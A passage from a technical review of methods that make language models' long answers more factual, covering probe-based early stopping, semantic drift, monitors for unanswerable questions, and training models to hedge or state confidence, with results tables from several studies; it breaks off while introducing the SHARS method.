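| After step 2, doubtful | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| After step 2, sound | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After step 1, doubtful | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| After step 1, sound | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Before step 1 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Waiting is better here because giving up yields 0.4 at any point and the steps carry no penalty. If a step does carry a penalty, taking the third one from doubtful working is worthwhile only when that penalty is below 0.125.

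### Stopping when the value falls too low

The middle strategy in the table is the rule that Davidov and colleagues propose. For a problem with one final answer, the value of a prefix is the chance that the answer will be right if the model writes on to the end:

$$V_t=P(\text{final answer right}\mid q,x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The system stops as soon as $V_t$ falls below $r$, the reward for abstaining. In the example, it continues the doubtful working after step 1, where the value is 0.41, and stops after step 2, where the value is 0.30.

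If the values are exact, this rule never does worse than always finishing, and it does strictly better if there is any chance that it stops. The proof is again by backward induction. At the last position before the answer, the rule earns the larger of $V_t$ and $r$. If the rule does no worse from some position onward, it also does no worse from one token earlier. When the value at that earlier position is below $r$, the rule stops and earns $r$, which is more than finishing would earn on average. Otherwise, the model writes the same token it would have written anyway and reaches a position where the rule does no worse. The result therefore holds back to the first token.

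The improvement may be small, though. The value was at least $r$ just before the latest token, so stopping can't gain more than the drop that token caused. If no token changes the chance of success by more than 0.05, and the rule stops 40% of answers partway through, the average reward rises by at most 0.02. When the value declines gradually, the main benefit is saved computation, which this reward doesn't include.

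A single check at a fixed position can beat the rule, because a prefix may recover. In the example, the working is doubtful after step 2 in 36.5% of cases, and a quarter of those would have recovered to a value of 0.9. The rule therefore loses 0.365 × 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.4), or about 0.046, which is the whole difference between 0.65 and 0.70. Davidov and colleagues call this the recovery surplus. If $\tau$ is the position at which the rule first stops, $J$ the average reward and $k$ the position of the fixed check, they prove that

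$$J_{\text{rule}}\ge J_{\text{check at }k}-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\tau<k\}\,\max(0,\,V_{k-1}-r)\big]$$

The surplus is zero when the fixed check comes before the first token, so the rule is always at least as good as deciding from the question alone. It is also zero if a prefix's value can never recover after falling below $r$. This condition is unlikely to hold for models that write "wait" and correct themselves.

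Davidov and colleagues also prove that the rule is optimal for a model that always chooses the best continuation. But such a model's chance of success never changes as it writes, so the system could decide equally well before the first token. Evidence for checking partway through an ordinary model's answer therefore has to come from experiments.

### Estimating the value and testing the rule

The value is unknown in practice, so Davidov and colleagues train a probe to estimate it. They have the model write complete solutions, then label every prefix of a solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The probe is a small two-layer network that estimates $V_t$ from the activations at each token. Training minimizes the sum over all tokens of binary cross-entropy, the loss Obeso and colleagues also used for their probes.

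The labels are crude, since a good first step gets a 0 if the model makes a mistake later, but they average out. If 30 of 100 solutions that pass through similar activations end correctly, the output with the lowest penalty is 0.3, which is the value. This output predicts how the whole attempt will end, whereas the probe used on SimpleQA halted an answer at one doubtful token.

The hardest test used OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, with thresholds that made the system abstain on 90% of them. Selective accuracy is the share of the remaining answers that are right:

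| Model | Answer everything | Best check before writing | Best check at token 100 | Value threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Accuracy rises sharply, but the models answer far fewer problems. Out of 1,000 problems, Phi-3 would answer only 100, getting 64 right and 36 wrong. If it answered all of them, it would get 160 right and 840 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, abstaining improves Phi-3's score from −3,200 to −80, which is still worse than never answering. Qwen's score improves from −1,850 to +55. On easier grade-school problems, where the models started at 87% and 88% accuracy, abstaining on 10% raised accuracy to 92%.

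The rule also saved time, stopping on average within the first 15% of the solution at 90% abstention. Probes trained on one set of problems worked nearly as well on the other. Since Davidov and colleagues chose each threshold to produce a given abstention rate, only the ranking of the estimates mattered. A system that takes $r$ from a payoff table needs calibrated estimates, and these were somewhat miscalibrated.

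The comparison doesn't include checking the finished solution. This would save no computation, but the three-step example suggests it could be more accurate, because it would keep solutions that recover.

### From one final answer to many claims

All of these are mathematics problems with one final answer. Davidov and colleagues also tested the rule on offensive language, where each response again got a single verdict. These tests don't show that the rule would work for an answer that makes dozens of separate claims.

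The rule itself carries over if the value becomes the expected total score of the claims still to come:

$$V_t=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\text{ after }t}s_i\Big]$$

where $s_i$ is the score of claim $i$, such as +1 if true and −4 if false. Suppose the model would write ten more claims about Lindqvist, seven of them true. The rest of the biography is then worth 7 − 12 = −5, so the system should stop. With a penalty of 1 for a false claim, the rest is worth +4 and the system should continue. Stopping also does less damage than in mathematics, because the reader keeps the true claims already written, whereas an abandoned solution leaves nothing.

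Training such a probe looks feasible. Davidov and colleagues prove that a squared-error penalty recovers the value when rewards are graded, so a developer could label each prefix of a finished biography with the total score of the claims that follow it.

However, the gains may be smaller for two reasons. A system that can omit one bad claim at a time seldom needs to stop, as discussed in the section on costs. A prefix is also probably less useful for predicting the rest of a biography than the rest of a proof, because later claims in a biography depend less on earlier ones. Much of the useful information may be how accurate the model is on the subject, which a probe can partly estimate before the model generates the first word.

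### True claims first, false ones later

A stopping rule would still help if true claims came mostly at the start. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, were the first to measure how strongly they do. They call the pattern semantic drift and score it by looking for the best place to cut an answer in two. Let $s_i$ be 1 if claim $i$ is true and 0 if it is false. For an answer of $N$ claims, the drift score is

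$$\max_k\;\frac12\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\le k}s_i+\frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i>k}(1-s_i)\right)$$

The score is the average of the share of true claims before the cut and the share of false claims after it, with a minimum number of claims on each side. The cut that gives the highest average is called the drift point. If the Lindqvist biography had put its six true claims first and its three false ones last, it would score 1. Its false claims are evenly spread, in third, sixth and ninth place, but with at least two claims on each side it still scores 0.71, because the score is calculated at the drift point.

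Spataru and colleagues' average score of 0.78 for 500 biographies written by Llama 2 is therefore less striking than it looks. They checked how often shuffling the claims would produce an equally high score, and found statistically significant drift in more than 40% of the biographies. Scores for Falcon, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were similar.

They then tried two ways of stopping. The simpler one uses the special token with which a model ends its text. If that token is among the five or ten most probable next tokens, the system picks it, even if another token is more probable. The other method writes three more biographies of the same person and measures how poorly each sentence matches the closest sentence in each of them. The system stops before the first sentence whose mismatch exceeds that of the opening sentence by a set percentage. For comparison, Spataru and colleagues also cut each biography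 at its true drift point, which a live system can't know. The last two columns here apply penalties of 1 and 4 per false claim to their averages:

| Stopping rule | Claims | Precision | True claims kept | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 45% | 100% | −4.8 | −77.8 |
| End token in top 5 | 14.5 | 58% | 43% | 2.3 | −15.9 |
| End token in top 10 | 5.4 | 70% | 19% | 2.2 | −2.6 |
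| Mismatch up 70% | 17.7 | 65% | 58% | 5.2 | −13.4 |
| Mismatch up 50% | 13.4 | 68% | 46% | 4.7 | −8.3 |
| Mismatch up 30% | 9.7 | 70% | 35% | 3.9 | −4.7 |
| True drift point | 10.0 | 82% | 42% | 6.3 | 0.8 |

Early stopping raised precision from 45% to about 70%, but the strictest settings kept only 19% to 35% of the true claims. With a penalty of 1, the gentlest mismatch rule scored best of the usable methods. With a penalty of 4, every usable method did worse than writing nothing, and even stopping exactly at the drift point barely broke even. In 37% of Llama 2's biographies, the drift point came within the first tenth of the claims, so there was little good text to save.

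Spataru and colleagues also had the model write five versions of each sentence and keep the most consistent one. Combined with the 50% mismatch rule, this left precision at about 67% and increased the length from 13.4 claims to 17.1, but it took several times the computation. On 5,000 general Wikipedia topics, stopping early whenever the end token was among the five most likely tokens improved two measures of agreement with the real article and worsened two others.

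Factuality declines much less over the course of an answer in newer models. Tu and colleagues saw it fall in later sentences for GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, as well as for open models. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that precision was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For topics other than people, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

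### Stopping when the question has no answer

Sometimes a model should stop during its private reasoning. If a user asks how old Lindqvist was when her flora was published, and the only source the model has doesn't give her birth year, more reasoning won't help. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for such cases. Without it, the 12 reasoning models they tested abstained on at most 9% of the unanswerable questions in each of four benchmarks.

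The monitor counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" in the reasoning. Xie and colleagues chose 102 phrases by comparing reasoning about 400 arithmetic problems with reasoning about the same problems after deleting some of the information. A developer then needs only examples of reasoning about answerable questions to set the threshold, which is convenient because nobody can predict all the ways users will leave out information.

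Every 250 tokens, one version of the monitor calculates the density of these phrases, which is their number divided by the number of tokens so far. It records the highest density reached in each answerable example. With 99 examples and a 5% limit on false stops, the threshold is the 95th smallest of those values. If a new answerable question resembles the examples, its highest density is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold and causes a false stop at most 5% of the time, however often the monitor checks.

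The other version borrows from renewal theory, which studies events separated by random gaps. If the gaps between phrases in normal reasoning have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $N_t$ phrases have appeared by token $t$, the monitor calculates

$$Z_t=\frac{N_t-t/\mu}{\sqrt{t\sigma^2/\mu^3}}$$

Suppose the gaps between phrases have a mean and standard deviation of 500 tokens. Normal reasoning would then contain about four phrases by token 2,000, with a standard deviation of two, so ten phrases give a $Z$ of 3. With eight checks and a 5% limit on false stops, the threshold is about 2.5, so the monitor stops the model. The 5% limit is only approximate because the calculation treats the gaps and the repeated checks as independent.

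These are the ranges across the four mathematics benchmarks:

| Rule | Answerable questions stopped | Unanswerable questions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on length | 0.6–20.7% | 9–62% |
| Entropy over possible answers | 1.3–19.4% | 15–55% |
| Renewal rule | 0.8–3.8% | 47–71% |
| Highest phrase density | 2.6–5.5% | 49–75% |

The density rule saved 41% to 70% of the tokens on unanswerable questions. It did worst on a benchmark with short reasoning, which often ended before the first check at 250 tokens.

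A probe trained to recognize unanswerable questions caught more of them than the density rule did, but it generalized less well to new kinds of questions. On two benchmarks unlike its calibration data, it wrongly stopped one 14-billion-parameter model on 31% of answerable questions and another on about 40%. The density rule wrongly stopped each model on 6% or fewer. Phrase counting also works when a company exposes the reasoning text but not the activations. But it can't catch a false memory that the model states confidently, such as 1912, because the reasoning will contain none of the 102 phrases.

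### Predicting whether more work will help

In a long report, stopping can also mean leaving a section as it is while continuing to work on others. *FrankenReport* (Jiang, Ramos et al., 2026) describes a system that makes this choice for each section. It first writes a sketch from the model's memory, which takes about 16 seconds. It can then verify the section with one round of search, or expand it through a longer exchange between two model agents, one asking questions and the other searching for answers. Verifying takes one unit of waiting time and expanding takes about four.

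A second, smaller model reads the draft and predicts the expected value of computation, which is the average gain in quality from moving on to a later stage:

$$\mathrm{EVC}_i=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\text{later draft}_i)-Q(\text{current draft}_i)\mid \text{question, plan, current draft}_i\big]$$

Here $Q$ is a quality score and $i$ is the section. Jiang and colleagues produced all three drafts for about 17,100 sections and trained the predictor on 80% of them. When time was short, choosing sections by its predictions improved quality up to four times as much as choosing them at random. For coherence, a tenth of the full budget recovered more than 90% of the quality achieved by expanding every section.

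Predictions of the gain from expanding a section were much worse for factual accuracy than for organization or coherence. Predictions made from the sketch had a correlation with the actual gain of 0.87 for organization, 0.70 for coherence and 0.28 for factual accuracy. Predictions of the accuracy gain made from the question alone were no better than chance. This makes sense, because a false date, unlike poor organization, is not apparent from reading the draft.

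Yet factual accuracy improved with more work: 60% of claims were supported in sketches, 62% after verification and 75% after expansion. If unsupported claims are false and lose 4 points each, expanding a ten-claim section gains 7.5 points for four units of time, and verifying it gains 1 point for one unit. Expansion therefore gains more per unit of time on average. Since nobody can reliably tell which sections need it, a system designed mainly for accuracy should expand by default and stop early only when time is very short.

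Readers may judge differently. Jiang and colleagues showed the drafts to 100 people, who most often rated the expanded version highest but sometimes preferred the sketch. The drafts had no citations, so these readers couldn't easily see which facts had support.

### Exhausted knowledge and spreading errors

A model should stop when it has run out of knowledge, which can be judged by the accuracy of the text still to come. In the Llama 2 biographies, only about a third of the claims after the drift point were true, so cutting them improves the score even with a penalty of 1. For GPT-4o, if the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography, and claims are evenly spread, precision in the other 400 words is about 89.5%. With a penalty of 4, claims are worth including when precision is above 80%, so the model should keep writing. With a penalty of 9, the break-even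 point is 90%, so the extra 400 words slightly lower the score.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether length itself lowers precision. They asked for a 200-word account of a person's career after an account of the person's early life. When the early-life account grew from about 100 to 400 words, precision in the career section barely changed, from 92.5% to 92.3%. Precision was lower when the model stayed on one topic. Two separate 400-word accounts, one of early life and one of career, had a combined precision of 86.0%, compared with 88.3% when each answer covered both topics in 200 words apiece. A model that can give no more accurate facts about someone's childhood may still be able to give many about their career, so it should switch topics first. Ending the whole answer makes sense once there are no topics left that it can cover accurately.

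Ending the answer early also makes sense when the system can detect that the remaining claims are poor but not which ones to omit. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found that scores based on token probabilities often have this limitation. They gave more than 50 models tasks with exactly one correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices. For many models, the AUC for separating right items from wrong ones within a single answer was between 0.45 and 0.7. Whole lines were easier to rank than single items.

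The other good reason to stop is that errors already in the answer will cause more. In one of the tasks, a model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G. Each output letter depends only on the input, so an earlier mistake gives the model no logical reason to make another. But Amit and colleagues found that changing correct letters in the prefix to wrong ones made the next letter less likely to be right. Correcting wrong letters helped, but not as much. The accuracy of the whole prefix mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. Accuracy also dropped with length itself, but 95% of that drop came within the first 67 letters.

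Unlike in the DNA task, Zhao and colleagues saw almost no effect on later facts when they altered one opening fact in biographies. The DNA task is repetitive, and the model may treat many wrong letters as a pattern to continue, whereas one wrong birthday provides little information about the rest of a person's life. The risk of early errors causing later ones is therefore a stronger reason to stop a calculation, a table or a chain of reasoning than a biography.

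Even then, if the text is still in a buffer, the system should first return to the last sound sentence and try again, stopping only if it keeps rejecting the new drafts. If the reader has already seen the errors, ending the answer prevents more of them but doesn't correct the earlier ones.

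## Deciding when and how to hedge a claim

A model can hedge a doubtful claim instead of stopping or dropping the claim, though the main difficulty is timing the hedge. At the biography payoffs, a hedge such as "She was probably born in 1912" is the best choice when the claim's probability is between about 0.67 and 0.86.

### A hedge comes before the detail it qualifies

In English, "probably" usually comes a few words before the doubtful date or name. But a probe can't score the date in "She was born in 1912" until the model has written it. By then the model can no longer insert "probably" before "born", though it can still add "though this is uncertain" after the date.

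The model can predict its uncertainty early enough to include a hedge in the sentence. Alternatively, the system can hold the sentence back, score it and rewrite it. The model can also finish the sentence without a hedge and state its confidence afterwards.

Anticipating uncertainty before answering seems possible, since the probes of Kossen and colleagues detected signs of it before the first word of an answer. This is easier for a model that reasons privately first. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a model that reasons about separate claims, gives each one a confidence, and uses those numbers to select what to include, so its confidence estimates are available before the first visible word.

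### LoGU: training a model to admit doubt

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained models to express uncertainty as they write, to correct two faults. "Uncertainty suppression" is failing to express uncertainty, as when a model states a guessed birth year as fact. "Uncertainty misalignment" is hedging the wrong claims, as when a model says it is unsure whether Lindqvist was a botanist but states a guessed birth year, 1912, as fact. Correcting only the first fault could make the second worse, because a model may learn to hedge without learning which claims to hedge.

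To make training examples, the researchers had GPT-4o split a model's answers into claims and check them against outside sources. GPT-4o then rewrote false claims as admissions of doubt, such as "I am not sure when [the person] was born", and joined the claims into a new answer. A cap limited these admissions to a chosen share of the text. With a 25% cap, the six true claims about Lindqvist allow two admissions, so the new answer would replace two of the three false claims with admissions and omit the third.

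The model first learned to imitate the rewritten answers. It then learned from pairs of answers to the same question, using direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer of each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The rewritten answer ranked above the original, and the original ranked above a deliberately bad version that expressed doubt about true claims and stated false ones plainly.

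An admission like "I am not sure when she was born" expresses doubt but leaves out the year, so it is closer to an omission than to a hedge like "probably 1912". It avoids the timing problem because the model never writes the doubtful year, but the reader loses a guess that might have been 75% likely to be right.

These are the average numbers of claims per answer for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The scores give 1 point for a true claim, 0 for an admission of doubt, and a penalty of 1 or 4 for a false claim:

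| Questions | Version | True | False | Admissions of doubt | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 17.7 | 27.9 | – | −10.2 | −93.9 |
| Biographies | LoGU | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.8 | −13.9 |
| General topics (LongFact) | Original | 28.4 | 4.6 | – | 23.9 | 10.2 |
| General topics (LongFact) | LoGU | 21.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 19.7 | 13.4 |

LoGU helped most where the model had been wrong most often. On LongFact, it removed 6.6 true claims to avoid 2.5 false ones, which is worthwhile if each true claim earns 1 point and each false claim loses 4, but not if each false claim loses only 1.

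Most of the improvement in biographies came from leaving out false claims. The number of false claims fell by 21 per biography, but the new answers contained only about six admissions of doubt each, so at least 15 false claims per biography were dropped without any such admission. The cap may be part of the reason, since it removed surplus false claims from the training examples.

To test whether the model expressed doubt in the right places, Yang and colleagues turned each admission of uncertainty into a short question. In biographies, Mistral failed to answer 81% of these questions correctly, so most of its doubt was justified. On LongFact the figure was 55%, so the model could have supplied the missing information in nearly half of the cases. That is still much better than chance, since only 14% of the original LongFact claims were false.

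The training examples should come from the model that will use them. Mistral's gaps in knowledge are a poor guide to Llama 3's. When Llama 3 was trained on examples built from Mistral's mistakes, its precision on biographies after the first stage was 46.8%, compared with 58.5% when it learned from its own mistakes. After both stages the difference was smaller, 69.2% compared with 71.4%.

### Choosing a hedge while the text is held back

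If the system can delay showing its text, it can hedge claims after writing the response and doesn't have to predict which hedges it will need. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a finished response to match a target level of confidence. The method takes hedges from a list that records how much confidence each one conveys, and tells a language model to change the tone but not the meaning.

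In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure to make training data, so that the final model could hedge without the delay. In their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, they sampled ten answers to each question from the model. The confidence in one answer is the share of the others that don't contradict it. A table based on research into how people interpret expressions of uncertainty turns that share into words. For example, a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 becomes "likely", and one between 0.80 and 0.90 becomes "very likely". The researchers then trained the model on the hedged answers. The procedure requires no fact-checking, because it compares the model's answers only with each other.

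Suppose three of ten answers give Lindqvist's birth year as 1912. If the draft is one of those three, only two of the other nine answers agree with it, so the confidence is 0.22, and the model learns to write "It is unlikely that Lindqvist was born in 1912." This reports the low confidence accurately but hardly answers the question. In testing on 932 difficult questions, one tuned model called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" 54% of the time. It would be better to write "I don't know" in those cases and keep hedges for answers that are worth offering.

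The researchers measured faithfulness by comparing how sure an answer sounds with how often the model's samples agree with it. The score is 1 minus the average gap, with each confidence level weighted equally. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.52 normally, 0.58 when told to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after tuning. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points on any of three question sets.

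Eikema and colleagues compared two positions for the hedge. One version put it in the same sentence as the answer, usually before the answer ("It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director"), and the other put it afterwards ("It is very likely"). The first version scored 0.05 to 0.12 higher on all three models tested, even though the model had to choose most of its hedges before writing the answer. So models can learn to predict their uncertainty, at least in answers with a single fact. They did not test long answers, where a model would have to predict its uncertainty about one detail among many.

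### LoVeC: a confidence number after each sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to put a number from 0 to 10 after every sentence. By that point, the model has the whole sentence to judge. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the better-rewarded ones. For an answer of $n$ sentences, the reward for confidence is

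$$r=\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\frac{f_i\ln c_i+(1-f_i)\ln(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

where $c_i$ is the stated confidence in sentence $i$ and $f_i$ is its factual accuracy according to a checking model, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The constants $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ only set the scale.

Because the reward is logarithmic, a model maximizes its average reward by stating its honest confidence. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Suppose a sentence has a 70% chance of being true. Stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61, before rescaling, compared with −0.76 for stating 0.9 and −0.69 for stating 0.5. The logarithmic reward also penalizes confident errors severely, since a false sentence receives −2.30 at a confidence of 0.9 but only −0.69 at 0.5.

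This reward doesn't discourage false sentences. A false sentence with confidence near 0 gets the same reward as a true one with confidence near 1, so a model could score well by writing obvious falsehoods and giving them low confidence. The researchers therefore added rewards for informative content and correct format. After training, the models' answers were about as long and accurate as before.

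They also trained a version on pairs of answers with identical text, one with accurate confidence numbers and the other with random wrong ones. The table below compares the methods on a fixed set of biographies, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and measured accuracy. Rank correlation measures how well the confidence numbers rank sentences by accuracy, where 100% is perfect.

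| Method | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for a number | 25.3% | 10.8% |
| LUQ, which compares repeated samples | 29.5% | 63.8% |
| LoVeC, imitation only | 25.8% | 56.0% |
| LoVeC, reinforcement learning | 4.2% | 64.7% |
| LoVeC, preference pairs | 7.3% | 65.6% |

LoVeC ranked sentences only slightly better than LUQ, so its main advantage here was calibration. Recalibrating LUQ's scores on a labeled sample might close much of the calibration gap, but LUQ would still be slow. On 792 answers from another small model, LoVeC was 20 times faster because it writes the confidence numbers in the same pass as the text.

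When the models wrote biographies themselves instead of rating fixed ones, the calibration error was 11.1% with reinforcement learning and 6.1% with preference pairs. The range in which hedging is worthwhile is only 19 percentage points wide, so an error of 11 points would put many claims on the wrong side of a threshold.

A single score for a whole sentence also doesn't show which claims are wrong. The second sentence of the Lindqvist biography contains seven claims, four of them true. A score of 6 out of 10 would be about right, but the reader couldn't tell from it that Uppsala is correct and 1912 is wrong. Shorter sentences would help. If the software holds each sentence until its score arrives, it can also check the claims one by one when the score is low.

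### Faithful hedges and calibrated hedges

A hedge is faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty and calibrated if it matches how often such claims are true. Suppose a model gives 1912 as Lindqvist's birth year in all ten samples, but the correct year is 1921. A faithful answer would be "1912" without a hedge, because the samples all agree. If the model's unanimous answers about obscure birth years are right only 70% of the time, a calibrated answer would be "probably 1912". Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong.

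A hedge can also be calibrated without being faithful. Suppose a model writes "I'm about 70% sure" after every claim and is right 70% of the time overall. Its hedges are calibrated, but they don't show that its samples agree about Lindqvist's profession and disagree about her birth year.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and found that faithfulness and calibration were only loosely related. Methods designed to match confidence to accuracy could reduce faithfulness. On one question set, two of them lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. The models' average faithfulness scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions to express uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple instructions for each question set. The researchers then used a language model to write better instructions,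 which told the answering model to reflect on its own confidence. These improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time.

Using a payoff table requires calibrated hedges, but faithfulness is still a useful starting point because it can be measured without checking facts. A developer could then check a few hundred answers to find out how often claims are true at each level of agreement among samples, and choose hedges accordingly. If birth years are right 70% of the time when all ten samples agree, the system should still write "probably" in those cases.

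### How well models hedge in practice

Hedging is hard to compare across models in open-ended biographies because each model can choose different details. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore contains about 4,000 questions that name the details to include, such as a film's director, release date and running time. Each detail also has its own short question with a known answer. If a model failed the short question all five times, the researchers counted the detail as unknown to it.

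In long answers, ten models from 2023 and 2024 expressed uncertainty about only 0.8% to 6% of the details they didn't know, even though they had been told to do so whenever they were unsure. They correctly gave 79% to 96% of the details they knew.

When the models did hedge, they often hedged the wrong details. Only 8% to 32% of the details that the closed models hedged counted as unknown to them, compared with 37% to 58% for the open models. These figures probably understate how often hedging was justified, because a detail counted as known if the model got it right even once in five attempts, and a model that is right only one time in five has good reason to hedge.

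The researchers also used LoGU's method to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on long answers. The share of unknown details that it hedged rose from 1% to 41%, but the share of known details it gave correctly fell from 82% to 58%. The published rates imply that, per 100 details, wrong statements fell from about 42 to 36 while correct ones fell from 57 to 38. This lowers the overall score at a penalty of 1 per error and raises it only slightly at a penalty of 4. Training on a mixture of long and short answers did better, with about 32 wrong statements and 45 correct. LoGU's results on open-ended biographies were much better, probably because the model could leave out details it didn't know, which is harder when the question asks for specific details.

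Newer models still don't hedge most of their wrong answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, a test from November 2026, the models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their correct ones. A hedge was therefore some evidence of an error, but the lack of one was only weak evidence that the answer was correct.

Instructions to hedge help some models much more than others. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked models short factual questions with and without an instruction to hedge when uncertain. They used AUC to measure how well the confidence in a model's wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUC from 0.62 to 0.82, but GPT-5's only from 0.50 to 0.53.

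A model might use hedges consistently but differently from people, for example by writing "perhaps" whenever it is 80% sure. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they calculated the average agreement among the model's samples when it used that phrase. If the average was 80% for "perhaps" and 95% for "almost certainly", a reader could in principle learn how much confidence each phrase indicates when that model uses it.

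Different phrases went with similar levels of agreement, and a phrase's meaning shifted between types of question. Much of the apparent consistency in the phrases' rank order came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan excluded sentences without a hedge, the correlation between rankings on different question sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

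MetaFaith-style prompts made hedging phrases even less distinct in the four models that Liu and Cohan tried them on. A developer can therefore treat a model's own hedge as a weak yes-or-no signal of uncertainty, but shouldn't rely much on whether the model wrote "possibly" or "probably". If that difference matters, software should choose the phrase using a calibrated score.

### What readers do with a hedge

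Well-placed hedges can make people less likely to accept false claims. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked with an AI system turn by turn. When the researchers hedged exactly the turns where the system was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct, unhedged turns barely changed. Even with perfect placement, people accepted about a third of the errors, so hedging a false claim reduces its harm but doesn't remove it.

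The results were less clear when the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty. It hedged 42 turns, 29 of which were wrong. Acceptance fell by 16 points on the errors it hedged and by 18 points on correct turns. Neither change was statistically significant in this small experiment, but the pattern suggests that misplaced hedges made people more cautious without making them better at spotting errors.

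Readers also disagree about what hedges mean. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 human ratings of how confident sentences sounded, and concluded that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70% confidence. Under the biography payoffs, the model should hedge a claim at 70% but omit one at 30%. Giving a number avoids this ambiguity, but a number after every sentence would make a biography tiresome to read. A reasonable compromise is to use one familiar hedge, such as "probably", and show the number to readers who want it.

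Too many hedges make an answer worse. Yang and colleagues asked people to rate LoGU biographies made with different caps on expressions of doubt. Raters found the version with a 20% cap the most helpful. It pointed out important gaps, such as a missing birth date. The version with a 60% cap scored noticeably lower on helpfulness and fluency.

### Why hedging everything scores badly

A model that hedges every claim never states a falsehood as fact, but its true claims are less useful to the reader. If the probability that Lindqvist was a botanist is 0.98, then under the biography payoffs, "Lindqvist was a botanist" has an expected payoff of 0.90, and "Lindqvist was probably a botanist" has one of 0.47. Hedging thirty such claims loses about 13 points.

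UNCLE describes a test in which Llama 3 was shown examples of answers with and without expressions of doubt, then asked short questions. It hedged 92% of the details it didn't know but correctly stated only 14% of those it did. The share of details it handled properly, by stating what it knew and hedging what it didn't, fell from 56% to 44%, a drop that a score based only on avoided errors would not show.

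Measuring calibration alone would not reveal uniform hedging either. Suppose that seven of ten claims each have a 90% chance of being true and the other three a 30% chance. On average, 72% are true, so a model that attaches "72% sure" to everything is perfectly calibrated. Under LoVeC's logarithmic score, however, the uniform hedge scores an average of −0.59 per claim, while stating 90% and 30% where they apply scores a better −0.41. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) explains that proper scoring rules give forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they really believe. These rules therefore discourage what forecasters call "hedging", which means reporting something else, such as a safe middle value.

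The faithfulness score used for MetaFaith and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning gives less protection against uniform hedging. It weights each level of confidence equally, so a model that described every answer as 50% likely would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, if its answers covered all the levels. This is close to the 0.78 that OLMo 2 reached after tuning, and above the best average of any model in the MetaFaith comparison of simple instructions. The tuned OLMo 2 varied its hedges, so it wasn't exploiting this weakness. But a developer who trains a model to maximize the score should also check how often the model hedges claims that it reliably gets right.

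## Checking and replacing a claim before the reader sees it

A system that holds its text in a buffer can check a doubtful claim and remove or replace it before anyone reads it, whereas a hedge leaves the claim in the answer with a warning. The best time to check is before the model writes the next sentence, because no later text depends on the claim yet.

To check a claim before the reader sees it, a probe needs a buffer of only a few tokens, but a method that questions the model about its claims needs to buffer the whole sentence.

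*Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) describes an early method that builds an answer one sentence at a time. The method samples several candidates for the next sentence and keeps the one that shares the most words with the others. This improved factuality by a relative 30%. But it always keeps one of the candidates, so if the model has no information about Lindqvist's childhood, the answer will contain the model's most typical guess.

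### SHARS, one sentence at a time

Li, Channing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, let the system reject every candidate. Their method, SHARS, works with any detector, but they use semantic entropy, so it needs no web search. It repeats these steps:

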